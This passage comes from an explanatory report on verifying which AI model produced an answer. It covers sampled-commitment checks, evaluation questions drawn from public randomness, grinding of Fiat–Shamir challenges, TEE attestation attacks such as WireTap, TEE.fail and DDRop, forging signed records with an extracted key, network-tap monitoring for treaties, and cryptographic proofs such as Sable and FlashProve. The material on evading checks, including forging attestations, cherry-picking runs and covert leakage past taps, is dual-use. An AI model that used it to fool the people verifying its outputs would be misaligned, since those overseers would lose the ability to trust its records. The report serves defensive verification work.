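3. Other computers on the network run the model on the prompt and answer, and compare their values with the committed ones at those positions, allowing for rounding.

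A cheating computer is much more likely to be caught if it must commit to its values before it learns which positions will be checked. Suppose it falsifies 10% of its values and the verifiers check 20 positions. If it commits first, it escapes detection with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it knows the positions in advance, it can compute those 20 correctly and never be caught. If it can have the positions redrawn ten times, its chance of escaping at least once rises to 73%. A verifiable random function gives only one result for each key and input, so the computer that assigns the work can't keep redrawing until it gets convenient positions.

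The verifiers must also commit to their results before revealing them, so a lazy one can't copy the others. If someone disputes a verdict, the network draws a new group of verifiers. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough if most verifiers in the whole network are honest. Later readers can inspect the public ledger, but they still rely on that assumption.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference, because the verifiers read a finished answer in one pass. This seems optimistic as a general figure, since the reading speeds that Karvonen and colleagues reported would put the figure at 20% to 33%.

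If a computer must commit to its values before the verifiers choose which ones to check, the verifiers can catch false computations, but they can't tell whether the computer chose among several genuine ones. It could generate 50 answers with the correct model, pick one and only then commit to it, and every value the verifiers checked would be correct.

### Letting a public value choose the questions

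A company that publishes an overall score for its model can cherry-pick questions as well as answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses a future public value to select the questions. The company and its auditors first fix the model, the program that generates questions, the scoring rules and the method for turning the public value into questions. Then they wait for the value, such as the result of a particular lottery draw. Once it is published, anyone can generate the same questions.

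The public value must be one the company can't influence. A lottery result is a good choice because anyone who could control it would profit more by winning the lottery. Couteau and colleagues also mention the League of Entropy, which regularly publishes random values for anyone to use.

The company scores its model once on the whole set of questions, and any number of auditors can reuse the results. The number of questions each side needs depends on g, the gap between an acceptable error in the company's claim and an error the auditor wants to catch. The company's number grows in proportion to 1/g² and the auditor's in proportion to 1/g. If g is 0.01, the company needs 10,000 questions and the auditor needs 100, before multiplying by constants.

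A simple version of the proof shows why the auditor needs to recheck so few scores. The company reports a score of 0 or 1 for every question, and the auditor rechecks a random sample. If the company's reported average is wrong by 10 percentage points, at least 10% of the individual scores must be false. The chance that 30 random rechecks miss all of them is at most 0.9^30, or about 4%.

This works only if the company doesn't know which 30 questions the auditor will recheck. If the lottery result also determined the rechecks, the company could report those 30 scores truthfully and falsify the rest. Couteau and colleagues state that the public value, here the lottery result, selects the questions but does not replace the fresh randomness inside the proof. Auditors can share the questions and the company's work, but each still needs a live exchange with the company.

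The guarantee also assumes that the company can't change the model after the draw. Otherwise it could train the model on the questions. Any later update to the model, the generator or the scoring rule requires a new proof.

The analysis assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model at a temperature above 0 can give different answers, so the public value would have to fix the sampling seeds too. Otherwise the company could sample several answers and report the one it preferred, and a recheck with a new seed could not show that a reported answer was false.

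### When the prover makes its own challenge

Cryptographic proofs can also be interactive or non-interactive. In an interactive proof, the prover commits to its data, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers it. In a non-interactive proof, the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing the commitment, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone can recompute the hash, so the prover can publish one proof that everyone can check.

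The prover can't pick the challenge directly, because any change to the commitment gives an unpredictable new hash. But it can change a random number in the commitment, look at the new challenge and start again if it doesn't like the result. A live verifier would notice the repeated attempts, but here they happen in private. If a false proof survives a random challenge with probability ε, a prover that makes Q attempts can succeed with a probability of up to

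Q × ε

The arithmetic is nearly the same as for cherry-picking, since 1 − (1 − p)^n is about n × p when n × p is small.

A proof that checks only a few samples is especially vulnerable to a prover who searches for a convenient challenge. Song describes a system called SLP that samples three of a model's internal blocks. If half the blocks were wrong, three random samples would miss them all about one time in eight, so a cheating prover would need about eight attempts to find a challenge that misses them. Song reports that searching for a convenient challenge takes 12.5 milliseconds, and that SLP therefore needs random challenges from an outside source.

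FlashProve-Next, Song's system for proving inference without a TEE, instead uses enough samples to make the search infeasible. By default, it is designed to catch any computation that is at least half wrong, measured by compute. Each random sample misses the wrong half with probability 1/2, so k samples all miss it with probability 2^−k.

Song allows for 2^64 attempts, or about 18 quintillion, over the lifetime of the service. The total probability of accepting a bad computation must stay below 2^−40, which is about one in a trillion. Half of that is reserved for other kinds of error, leaving 2^−41 for the samples:

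2^64 × 2^−k ≤ 2^−41

The smallest k that satisfies this is 105. The system needs 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. The pools cover calculations on the input, calculations for the generated text, and the choice of tokens. Separate pools are necessary because the answer may be a small part of the work. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generation accounts for about 5% of the computation. With a single pool, the system would tolerate a provider that used a model needing less computation for the entire answer.

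FlashProve-Next also has a mode in which an outside party supplies the seed for the samples. This mode uses 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all, less than half as many as the other mode, but the two don't offer the same level of protection. The external-seed mode allows for 2^30 attempts, about a billion, and accepts an error of 2^−20, about one in a million. Song's figures for the intermediate cases separate the two effects.

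| Attempts allowed | Error target | Samples per pool | Samples in three pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 2^−20 | 51 | 153 |
| 2^30 | 2^−40 | 71 | 213 |
| 2^64 | 2^−20 | 85 | 255 |
| 2^64 | 2^−40 | 105 | 315 |

The external-seed mode needs 54 fewer samples per pool, 34 because it allows for fewer attempts and 20 because its error target is weaker. With the stricter target of one in a trillion, the mode would need 213 samples in all.

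Both modes can miss computations that are less than half wrong. If 10% of a computation is wrong, each sample has a 90% chance of missing the problem, so the non-interactive mode would need 691 samples per pool to catch it.

Taking enough samples isn't sufficient, because the proof contains several challenges in sequence, and later ones check that the prover did the arithmetic on the samples correctly. A cheating prover could accept an unfavourable set of samples and use its remaining attempts on a weaker, later challenge. Song therefore makes the error in every round very small. In one later round, for example, each check misses a false value with a probability of at most 0.55, so the system makes 123 checks to reduce the error to about 2^−106.

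All these calculations concern false proofs. Adding samples doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because a proof of a hand-picked genuine run is true.

In the external-seed mode, the server sends a commitment to its run when it finishes the answer. The client or auditor saves this commitment, releases an unpredictable seed, and later checks the proof against the saved commitment and seed. Whoever does this then knows that the server committed before it received the seed. Someone who receives only the finished proof can't confirm that order and has to trust the person who saved the commitment.

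## How much must the verifier trust the hardware?

Nonces, logs and timestamps all depend on a signature that only a genuine, intact chip should be able to make. When a regulator checks the letting company's record, the signature shows that someone used the right key. The regulator then has to accept four more things that the record can't prove:

1. The manufacturer created the chip's keys properly, kept its own root key secret and never certified a false chip.
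2. The manufacturer's firmware measures programs correctly.
3. The isolation works, so the machine's owner can't change the program or read its keys while it runs.
4. Nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted a signing key.

The fourth matters most here because the prover often owns the machine. In the usual case for TEEs, a customer rents a computer from a cloud company and wants to keep data from that company's staff and from hackers. A customer who wanted to cheat would have no physical access to the hardware. A provider that presents records from its own servers has a motive to cheat, physical access to the hardware and as much time as it likes.

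### Flaws that an update can fix

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it let a malicious host forge attestation reports using only software, and it worked every time.

AMD fixed the flaw with new firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists November and December 2025 updates for its server chips, along with the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in a report from each chip. AMD's signing keys are specific to the firmware version, so a machine with the old firmware should not be able to pass as an updated one.

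Old records are a harder problem. Suppose the tribunal reads a report apparently signed by an AMD chip in October 2025. The chip's firmware was current at the time, and a careful verifier would have accepted the report. The tribunal now knows that someone could have forged it, and nothing in the report shows whether anyone did.

Intel (2026) also released a firmware update in August for a high-severity flaw in TDX on some Xeon 6 processors. A verifier therefore has to keep its list of acceptable firmware versions current, and even then it can't rule out unreported flaws.

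### Attacks on the machine itself

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap on 30 September 2025 and TEE.fail four weeks later. Both attacks require physical access and let the researchers forge reports that passed Intel's checks. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of WireTap's equipment at less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

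*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, describes how researchers forged reports using two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. With WireTap, researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received its secret seed. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified as `UpToDate`, Intel's highest trust level.

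A third physical attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. On Intel TDX, the researchers replaced a virtual machine's launch measurement, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one by presenting a false measurement with a genuine signature.

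| Attack | Made public | Hardware affected | Physical access | Equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Yes | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX reports passed |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | About $1,000 | Forged TDX reports passed |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | No | None | Forged AMD reports passed until AMD's update |
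| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, briefly | Under $200 | A false TDX measurement passed |

TEE.fail also extracted cryptographic keys from virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. If a service creates a signing key inside the TEE and uses it to sign every answer, an attacker who extracts that key could sign any answer, even if AMD's attestation key stayed safe.

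GPUs do not solve this problem. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with extracted keys could also defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without TEE protection. The verifier relies on the CPU's report to identify the model and the prompt, and a forged report can contain anything.

### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD both said their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors and says the research does not change Intel's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks from what its technology protects against, according to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave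 defenses* (2025).

Manufacturers sometimes fix problems outside their stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a firmware flaw that AMD patched as an extra precaution, even though exploiting it requires physical access. But the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail is in the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that no firmware update can remove it, so the affected machines will always have it.

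The exclusion is reasonable for a company that sells chips to guarded data centres. But a verifier who trusts a report from a machine in the prover's own building is relying on a protection that the manufacturer does not offer.

### What a forger can do with one key

Suppose the letting company has extracted a signing key from its server. A tenant sends a question and a fresh nonce. An employee types "No" as the answer and hashes it together with the question, the nonce, the published hash of the weights and the correct sampling seed. The employee then uses the key to sign a report containing this hash and the expected measurement. Every check passes, although no model has run.

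The nonce doesn't prevent forgery, because the forger can include it in the forged record. Deriving the seed from the nonce helps only if the verifier can rerun the model. With the key, the company can attribute any sentence to the model with no effort, whereas cherry-picking limited it to answers that the model sometimes gives.

One extracted key therefore undermines every conclusion that rests on a report the key could have signed, even a genuine report, because the verifier can't tell it from a forgery. An outside timestamp can show that a report was made before the theft, but the verifier may not know when the theft happened.

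The damage can also spread beyond one company, because a forger can use one machine's key anywhere. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, someone with a single compromised server, even one in a garage, can forge a record for any service the verifier checks this way.

If the model's weights are public, the verifier can still rerun the prompt with the agreed seed, and an invented "No" will probably not match. The company could also have several independent operators run the same request on deterministic servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that one honest operator is then enough to reveal a false answer. If each of three operators independently had a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all three were would be 0.1%. The article also warns that adding operators weakens secrecy, because each one that holds a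 secret could leak it.

### Establishing who holds the machine

An attestation report does not show who has physical access to the processor. The obvious remedy is to accept reports only from machines in known, well-guarded places. WireTap's researchers recommended that networks stop admitting strangers based on a report alone. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the two attacks already had additional entry controls or added them.

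Large cloud companies can provide good physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of these, attach it to a live machine and leave, probably with help from several people. The verifier still relies on the company's staff, because one insider with 15 minutes at the right machine could be enough to carry out the attack.

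The verifier also needs evidence that the machine really is in the data centre, and the clouds differ in what they supply:

- **Amazon** signs Nitro's attestation documents itself, so a valid signature also shows that the program ran on Amazon's servers.
- **Microsoft** adds a chain of certificates showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure, though outsiders can't match the software underneath to its published source code.
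- **Google** had no equivalent signature for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines when the Ritual employee compared them. Anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

Jin and colleagues' records have an advantage over records from a developer's own Intel server, because a bot developer who rents a Nitro machine has no physical access to it. Nitro does not encrypt memory and offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access, but a user who suspects the developer may have no reason to suspect Amazon.

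Intel has proposed a more general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has an identifier that appears in its reports, and the company that runs the data centre signs a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which makes old endorsements useless to anyone holding a stolen key. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's chips.

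An endorsement is only as trustworthy as the company that signs it, so the signer has to be independent. If the company renting out the machine runs its own data centre, its endorsement only confirms that the machine is held by the party with a motive to forge records. Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a particular machine. That avoids relying on the operator's word, but someone has to check each processor, and a visit does not show who had access later.

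### Measuring where a machine is

Timing offers some evidence of location, because no signal travels faster than light. If a machine answers a random challenge within 2 milliseconds, the challenge and the reply together travelled at most 600 km, so the machine is no more than 300 km away. Measurements from several places narrow the area further.

The sealed computation proposal builds on this idea. A small trusted program in the TEE cuts the model off from the network before the model can read the request, and reconnects it only after the model has committed to its answer. The trusted program signs the time and the measured location at both points, so the client knows no computer elsewhere helped produce the answer.

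However, the trusted program's statements rely on the same hardware as everything else, so someone with an extracted key could sign a false location. Even if the verifier does the timing itself, the forger can put an ordinary computer with the key in the right city. Timing also can't show that the machine is behind a particular locked door, because a circle 300 km across, or even 3 km, contains many buildings.

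Attested connections have a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A record is less exposed if the measured program signs the answer, because the signature stays with the text whichever server the client reaches. However, the signature doesn't show which building the answer came from either.

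### The case for relying on attestation in business

A business customer can reasonably decide that attestation is good enough. It still protects against the most common worries, such as a provider that quietly changes the model, a careless administrator or a hacker who has taken over the operating system. To carry out a physical attack, someone must decide to commit fraud, obtain equipment and use it without a colleague revealing it. In October 2025, The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

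*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, making the economic argument. Glaze argues that confidential computing cannot remove the need to trust the host, because no security layer is perfect. In Glaze's view, its purpose is to make it too expensive to force a company to hand over customers' data. A cloud company that ordered staff to steal from its customers would risk a business worth billions if one person spoke out.

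A reader objected that the article first explains why TEEs can't be trusted and then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. Its author replied that the attacks work when the attacker holds the machine, and a cloud company's endorsement shows that someone else holds it. That answers the objection for theft by the prover, but the author concedes that it does not deal with governments that can compel the cloud company to cooperate.

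The argument is strongest when three different companies make the chip, run the data centre and present the record. If the letting company rented a server from a large cloud provider, forging a record would be much harder than running the model for another two minutes and cherry-picking an answer. The argument is weaker for a large AI developer with its own data centres. The $1,000 cost of the equipment is trivial compared with the value of a favourable safety audit, so the deterrent is the risk of exposure, but a forged report contains no trace of the forgery.

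### The case against relying on it between rival states

Rival governments have much less reason to trust the hardware. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit how they use AI, and each wants evidence that the other complies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the worst case, in which each government cooperates with all of its domestic companies. A state could then own the data centre, employ the guards and influence the chip maker.

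A TEE can't settle a dispute between such parties, because its evidence depends on one manufacturer in one country. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. The Ritual employee speculates that Intel and AMD keep key material for every processor they ship, in which case a government could force them to hand it over.

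Building a special chip that both sides trust would also be very difficult. Cankaya cites researchers who hid malicious changes in a chip without adding any circuitry, which made the changes almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

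Cankaya therefore proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. The system would work like this:

1. Simple devices called network taps hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They send out only the hashes, and both sides receive the same ones.
2. The operator keeps the original data inside the facility, or keeps what it needs to recreate them.
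3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room with at least three computers. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. Each computer reruns the declared work and checks that it gives the recorded output. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both sides see it.

The parts that both sides must trust contain no processors. For example, a splitter that copies the signal in an optical fibre can be little more than two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

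The verifier does not need to check everything, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if the other side catches it once. Cankaya argues that cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

The taps could also expose cherry-picking, which an individual attested record can't do. If someone sent the lease question to the servers 50 times, the taps would hash all 50 exchanges, and the operator would have to produce any that the verifier picked. A program inside the monitored group could still run the model 50 times and send out only one answer. Cankaya suggests comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done in that time, which might reveal the missing runs if there were enough of them.

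The whole design depends on physical security. The two sides would have to monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, protect the cables to the taps, and watch for radio and acoustic signals that bypass the taps. Cankaya aims to keep the leak below kilobits per second, not to block every hidden signal. At 16 bits per token, one kilobit per second could carry about 60 tokens per second, which is enough for a single conversation but far too little to run a large service in secret.

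Guards who control access to a data centre make attacks such as TEE.fail much harder, but they can't inspect what the manufacturer put inside the chip. Using TEEs there would therefore still require the states to trust the manufacturer. In Cankaya's design, each state instead relies on processors from its own suppliers and on comparing their results, though attestation could still serve as an additional layer.

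The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its faults. Engineers have built some of the components but have not tested the complete system against determined attackers. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps securely, or how the two governments would tell a deliberate violation from a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be deployable in weeks or months.

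## What do cryptographic proofs of inference add to hardware attestation?

The validity of a cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on a key inside a chip, so nobody can forge one with a stolen signing key. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights and sends a proof with each answer. The verifier checks mathematically that a model with those weights produced the answer, without needing the weights or a GPU.

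Until recently, such proofs took far too long to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a computation typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as running it. The paper cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Two 2026 systems, *Sable* and Anthropic's FlashProve, have reduced the work of proving to between 41 and 94 times that of ordinary inference.

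### How a short proof can check a long calculation

Running a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens takes hundreds of trillions of additions and multiplications. A verifier who checked a few of them at random would almost certainly miss a single false one. A succinct proof is much shorter than the calculation and much quicker to check, yet it exposes even one false step. In outline, Solberg's *Sable* works like this:

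1. The prover records the trace, which consists of all the intermediate numbers in the calculation, and commits to it with a Merkle tree.
2. Each step of the model becomes an equation. If a step multiplies a by b and gets c, then a × b − c must be zero.
3. The verifier's random choices give each equation its own multiplier. The prover multiplies every a × b − c by its multiplier and claims that the results add up to zero. If even one equation is false, the total is almost certainly not zero.
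4. The verifier checks this total with a method called sumcheck, which spares it from adding up the terms.

A small example shows how sumcheck works. Take the formula f(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 10 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier can confirm it as follows:

- The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open, and sends the result, 4x + 3. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 7, which add up to 10 as claimed.
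- The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 23. It sends f(5, y) = 13y + 5, which gives 5 and 18, and these add up to 23.
- The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The prover's last formula gives 57, and so does f(5, 4).

A prover who claimed a total of 11 would have to start by sending a formula other than 4x + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover must then defend. In *Sable*, the verifier picks random values from about 2^124 possibilities. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of a trillion terms takes about 40 rounds. In a real proof, the prover supplies the values needed for the final check, along with evidence that they match the committed trace.

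Some of a model's functions, such as exponentials, don't reduce to simple equations, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. A 16,384-token run of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 600 billion recorded numbers and 700 billion table lookups.

To save time, *Sable* calculates with remainders after division by 2,130,706,433. This makes 5 and 2,130,706,438 count as the same number, so a dishonest prover could substitute one for the other and still satisfy an equation. The proof therefore also has to show that the values stay within limits that prevent this substitution.

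The prover can use the Fiat–Shamir transform to replace the verifier's random choices with hashes. Solberg calculates that, if the hash function behaves like a truly random one, each attempt to cheat succeeds with probability at most 2^−103. Even a prover that made 2^64 attempts would have at most about a one in 550 billion chance of succeeding.

### What zero knowledge adds

A succinct proof can still reveal information about the model. *Sable* gives the verifier values calculated from the trace, and Solberg estimates that such proofs would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 answers. The current version of *Sable* is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

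A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Typically, the prover mixes random numbers into its data so that the values the verifier sees could equally have come from other weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights this way, though Solberg notes that each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. With FlashProve-Next, Song aims to hide the system prompt and the model's unseen reasoning as well.

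Zero-knowledge proofs protect the provider's secrets. The provider can still read the client's prompt, whereas a TEE can keep the prompt from the people who run the server.

### Which assumptions disappear

With a proof, the regulator no longer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, the TEE's isolation or the people who guard the machine. Song adds that attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Proofs also stay reliable for longer than attestations, because the tribunal can still rely on a proof made today if researchers find a flaw in a processor next year.

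The verifier still has to trust the hash function, the mathematics of the proof and the software that checks it. It also has to get the weight commitment from a reliable source. For a public model, anyone can recompute *Sable*'s commitment from the published weights. For a private one, the commitment shows only that the weights stay the same, as with Tinfoil's root hash.

The software that checks the proofs is complicated enough to need its own evidence that it works correctly. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's developers proved the main security properties of their protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean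 protocol and the running code all match, so a person has to compare them. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally checked. A bug in it should not cause a false proof to pass, but could reveal the model's weights.

A proof shares other limits with attestation. A proven answer can still be wrong, and the company can still refuse to give one. The company can also cherry-pick answers unless the proof covers token sampling.

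### What *Sable* proves

*Sable*'s proof covers a whole reply: every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and the random draws from the nonce-based seed.

On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, proving a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, and a 16,384-token run took 398 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Renting the GPU for long enough to prove 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, a price that would be acceptable for an audit but not for every message in a busy chat service. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. An auditor who wanted to check 1,000 answers of that length would have to download about 141 GB and run one core for more than five hours.

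These proofs concern a version of Qwen that calculates only with whole numbers. Solberg gave this version and the original the same Wikipedia text, and both rated the same token most likely to come next at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg attributes about a third of this gap to using 8-bit numbers in one part of the model.

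Two versions that disagree at one position in seven would soon write different answers, but the answers may be equally good. For two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A verifier can therefore treat the whole-number version as similar in ability to the original, but not as a substitute for it when the exact words matter.

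### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic had publicly promised a "prototype of provable inference", a way to make outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May workshop co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes the commitment. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

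Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the purpose is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg, who developed a competing system, describes a narrower default. One proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the most likely next token. If the window contains the tenant's question and the words "The tenant may leave", the proof could show that the model rates "early" as the most likely next word, but not that the model wrote the words before it.

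An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring the most likely token each time. FlashProve doesn't check sampling in either setting, so a verifier can't use a nonce to hold the provider to one draw. Solberg also points out that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. For example, the company could cut "The tenant may leave early if the landlord agrees" after "early" and still have a valid proof. *Sable* prevents this by proving that a stopping condition was met.

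FlashProve's main achievement is scale. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the prover's work depends on that smaller number. FlashProve also processes finished text in one pass instead of proving each token as the server generates it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on a single NVIDIA H100.

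That speed applies to batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes between 221 and 226 seconds. A single request runs at 17.4 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about 59 seconds. Before serving any requests, the provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment to its weights.

Each proof is 18.78 MB, about a seventh the size of *Sable*'s for 4,096 tokens, and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Pogorelec puts the GPU time at about 72 times that of normal inference, or 94 times when the ordinary server is busiest and most efficient.

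FlashProve also replaces the original model with a whole-number version. Solberg cites FlashProve's developers, who found that this version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. The developers didn't run task benchmarks like Solberg's.

Anthropic has therefore delivered the prototype it promised, though Constantin quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The published results are for Meta's model, not Anthropic's Claude, and the 1,024-token limit is too low for many ordinary conversations.

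### Proofs for smaller models

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove complete answers from two families of much smaller models. Their system proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which they say is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier systems. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

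DeepProve gains much of its efficiency by checking the finished text. Proving the generation process directly would make the proof grow with the square of the answer's length or require a computationally intensive simulation of the computer's memory. According to its code repository, DeepProve also works with Llama 2, and its proofs extend to the choice of the highest-scoring token. This covers answers generated at temperature 0.

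Companies are also trying to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens and uses whole numbers for matrix multiplication, and the company calls both limits temporary.

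### Exact whole numbers or approximate floating-point numbers

Commercial servers normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding makes results depend on the batch. Solberg argues that a proof needs an exactly defined calculation. *Sable* therefore defines a whole-number model, which the provider has to serve to its customers. If the letting company serves the ordinary model to tenants and the whole-number one to an auditor, the proofs the auditor receives don't apply to what the tenants receive.

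Song objects that providers won't want to replace their production systems. If providers keep those systems, the original model and the whole-number version will sometimes produce different outputs, especially in long texts or when two tokens are nearly tied. An honest provider then can't prove the answer it sent. These failures also undermine zero knowledge. They depend on numbers hidden inside the model, so anyone who sees enough failures can learn something about those numbers.

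FlashProve-Next instead checks the floating-point calculation that the server performed. While the server runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. The prover commits to these records, and the proof recalculates a random selection of blocks. A block passes if its recorded output is within a set rounding error of the recalculated one. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors don't build up from one block to the next. Song tested these error limits on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other calculations across five models, and found no false alarms.

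The proof shows that the provider holds a trace that fits its published commitment and produced the visible answer. It doesn't show which machine made the trace, or when. Song considers this enough to stop a provider from saving money by cheating, because making a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference.

Second, the share of wrong computation and the share of wrongly chosen tokens are both below a public threshold. The default threshold is one half, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose this level to catch shortcuts that affect a whole answer, such as using a cheaper model, which makes practically every block wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would multiply the cost of proving by about 6.6.

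The tolerance also leaves room for a provider to skip some computation. In long texts, the provider can ignore earlier tokens that barely influence the next one, and the change may be no larger than a rounding error. Song measured how much computation this could save on Qwen3-4B if the provider knew exactly which tokens to ignore. With texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it could save 34% to 55%, or 19% to 37% if the software recorded one more value.

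For a tenant, the token threshold is the greater weakness. If the provider replaces a single "Yes" with "No" in a 500-token answer, it changes 0.2% of the tokens, far below even a 10% threshold. FlashProve-Next is therefore much better at showing that the provider ran the right model than that every word came from it. An exact proof like *Sable*'s would fail if one token were wrong.

FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage. Proving one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for this version of the prover as an open question.

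### Checking only one path through the model

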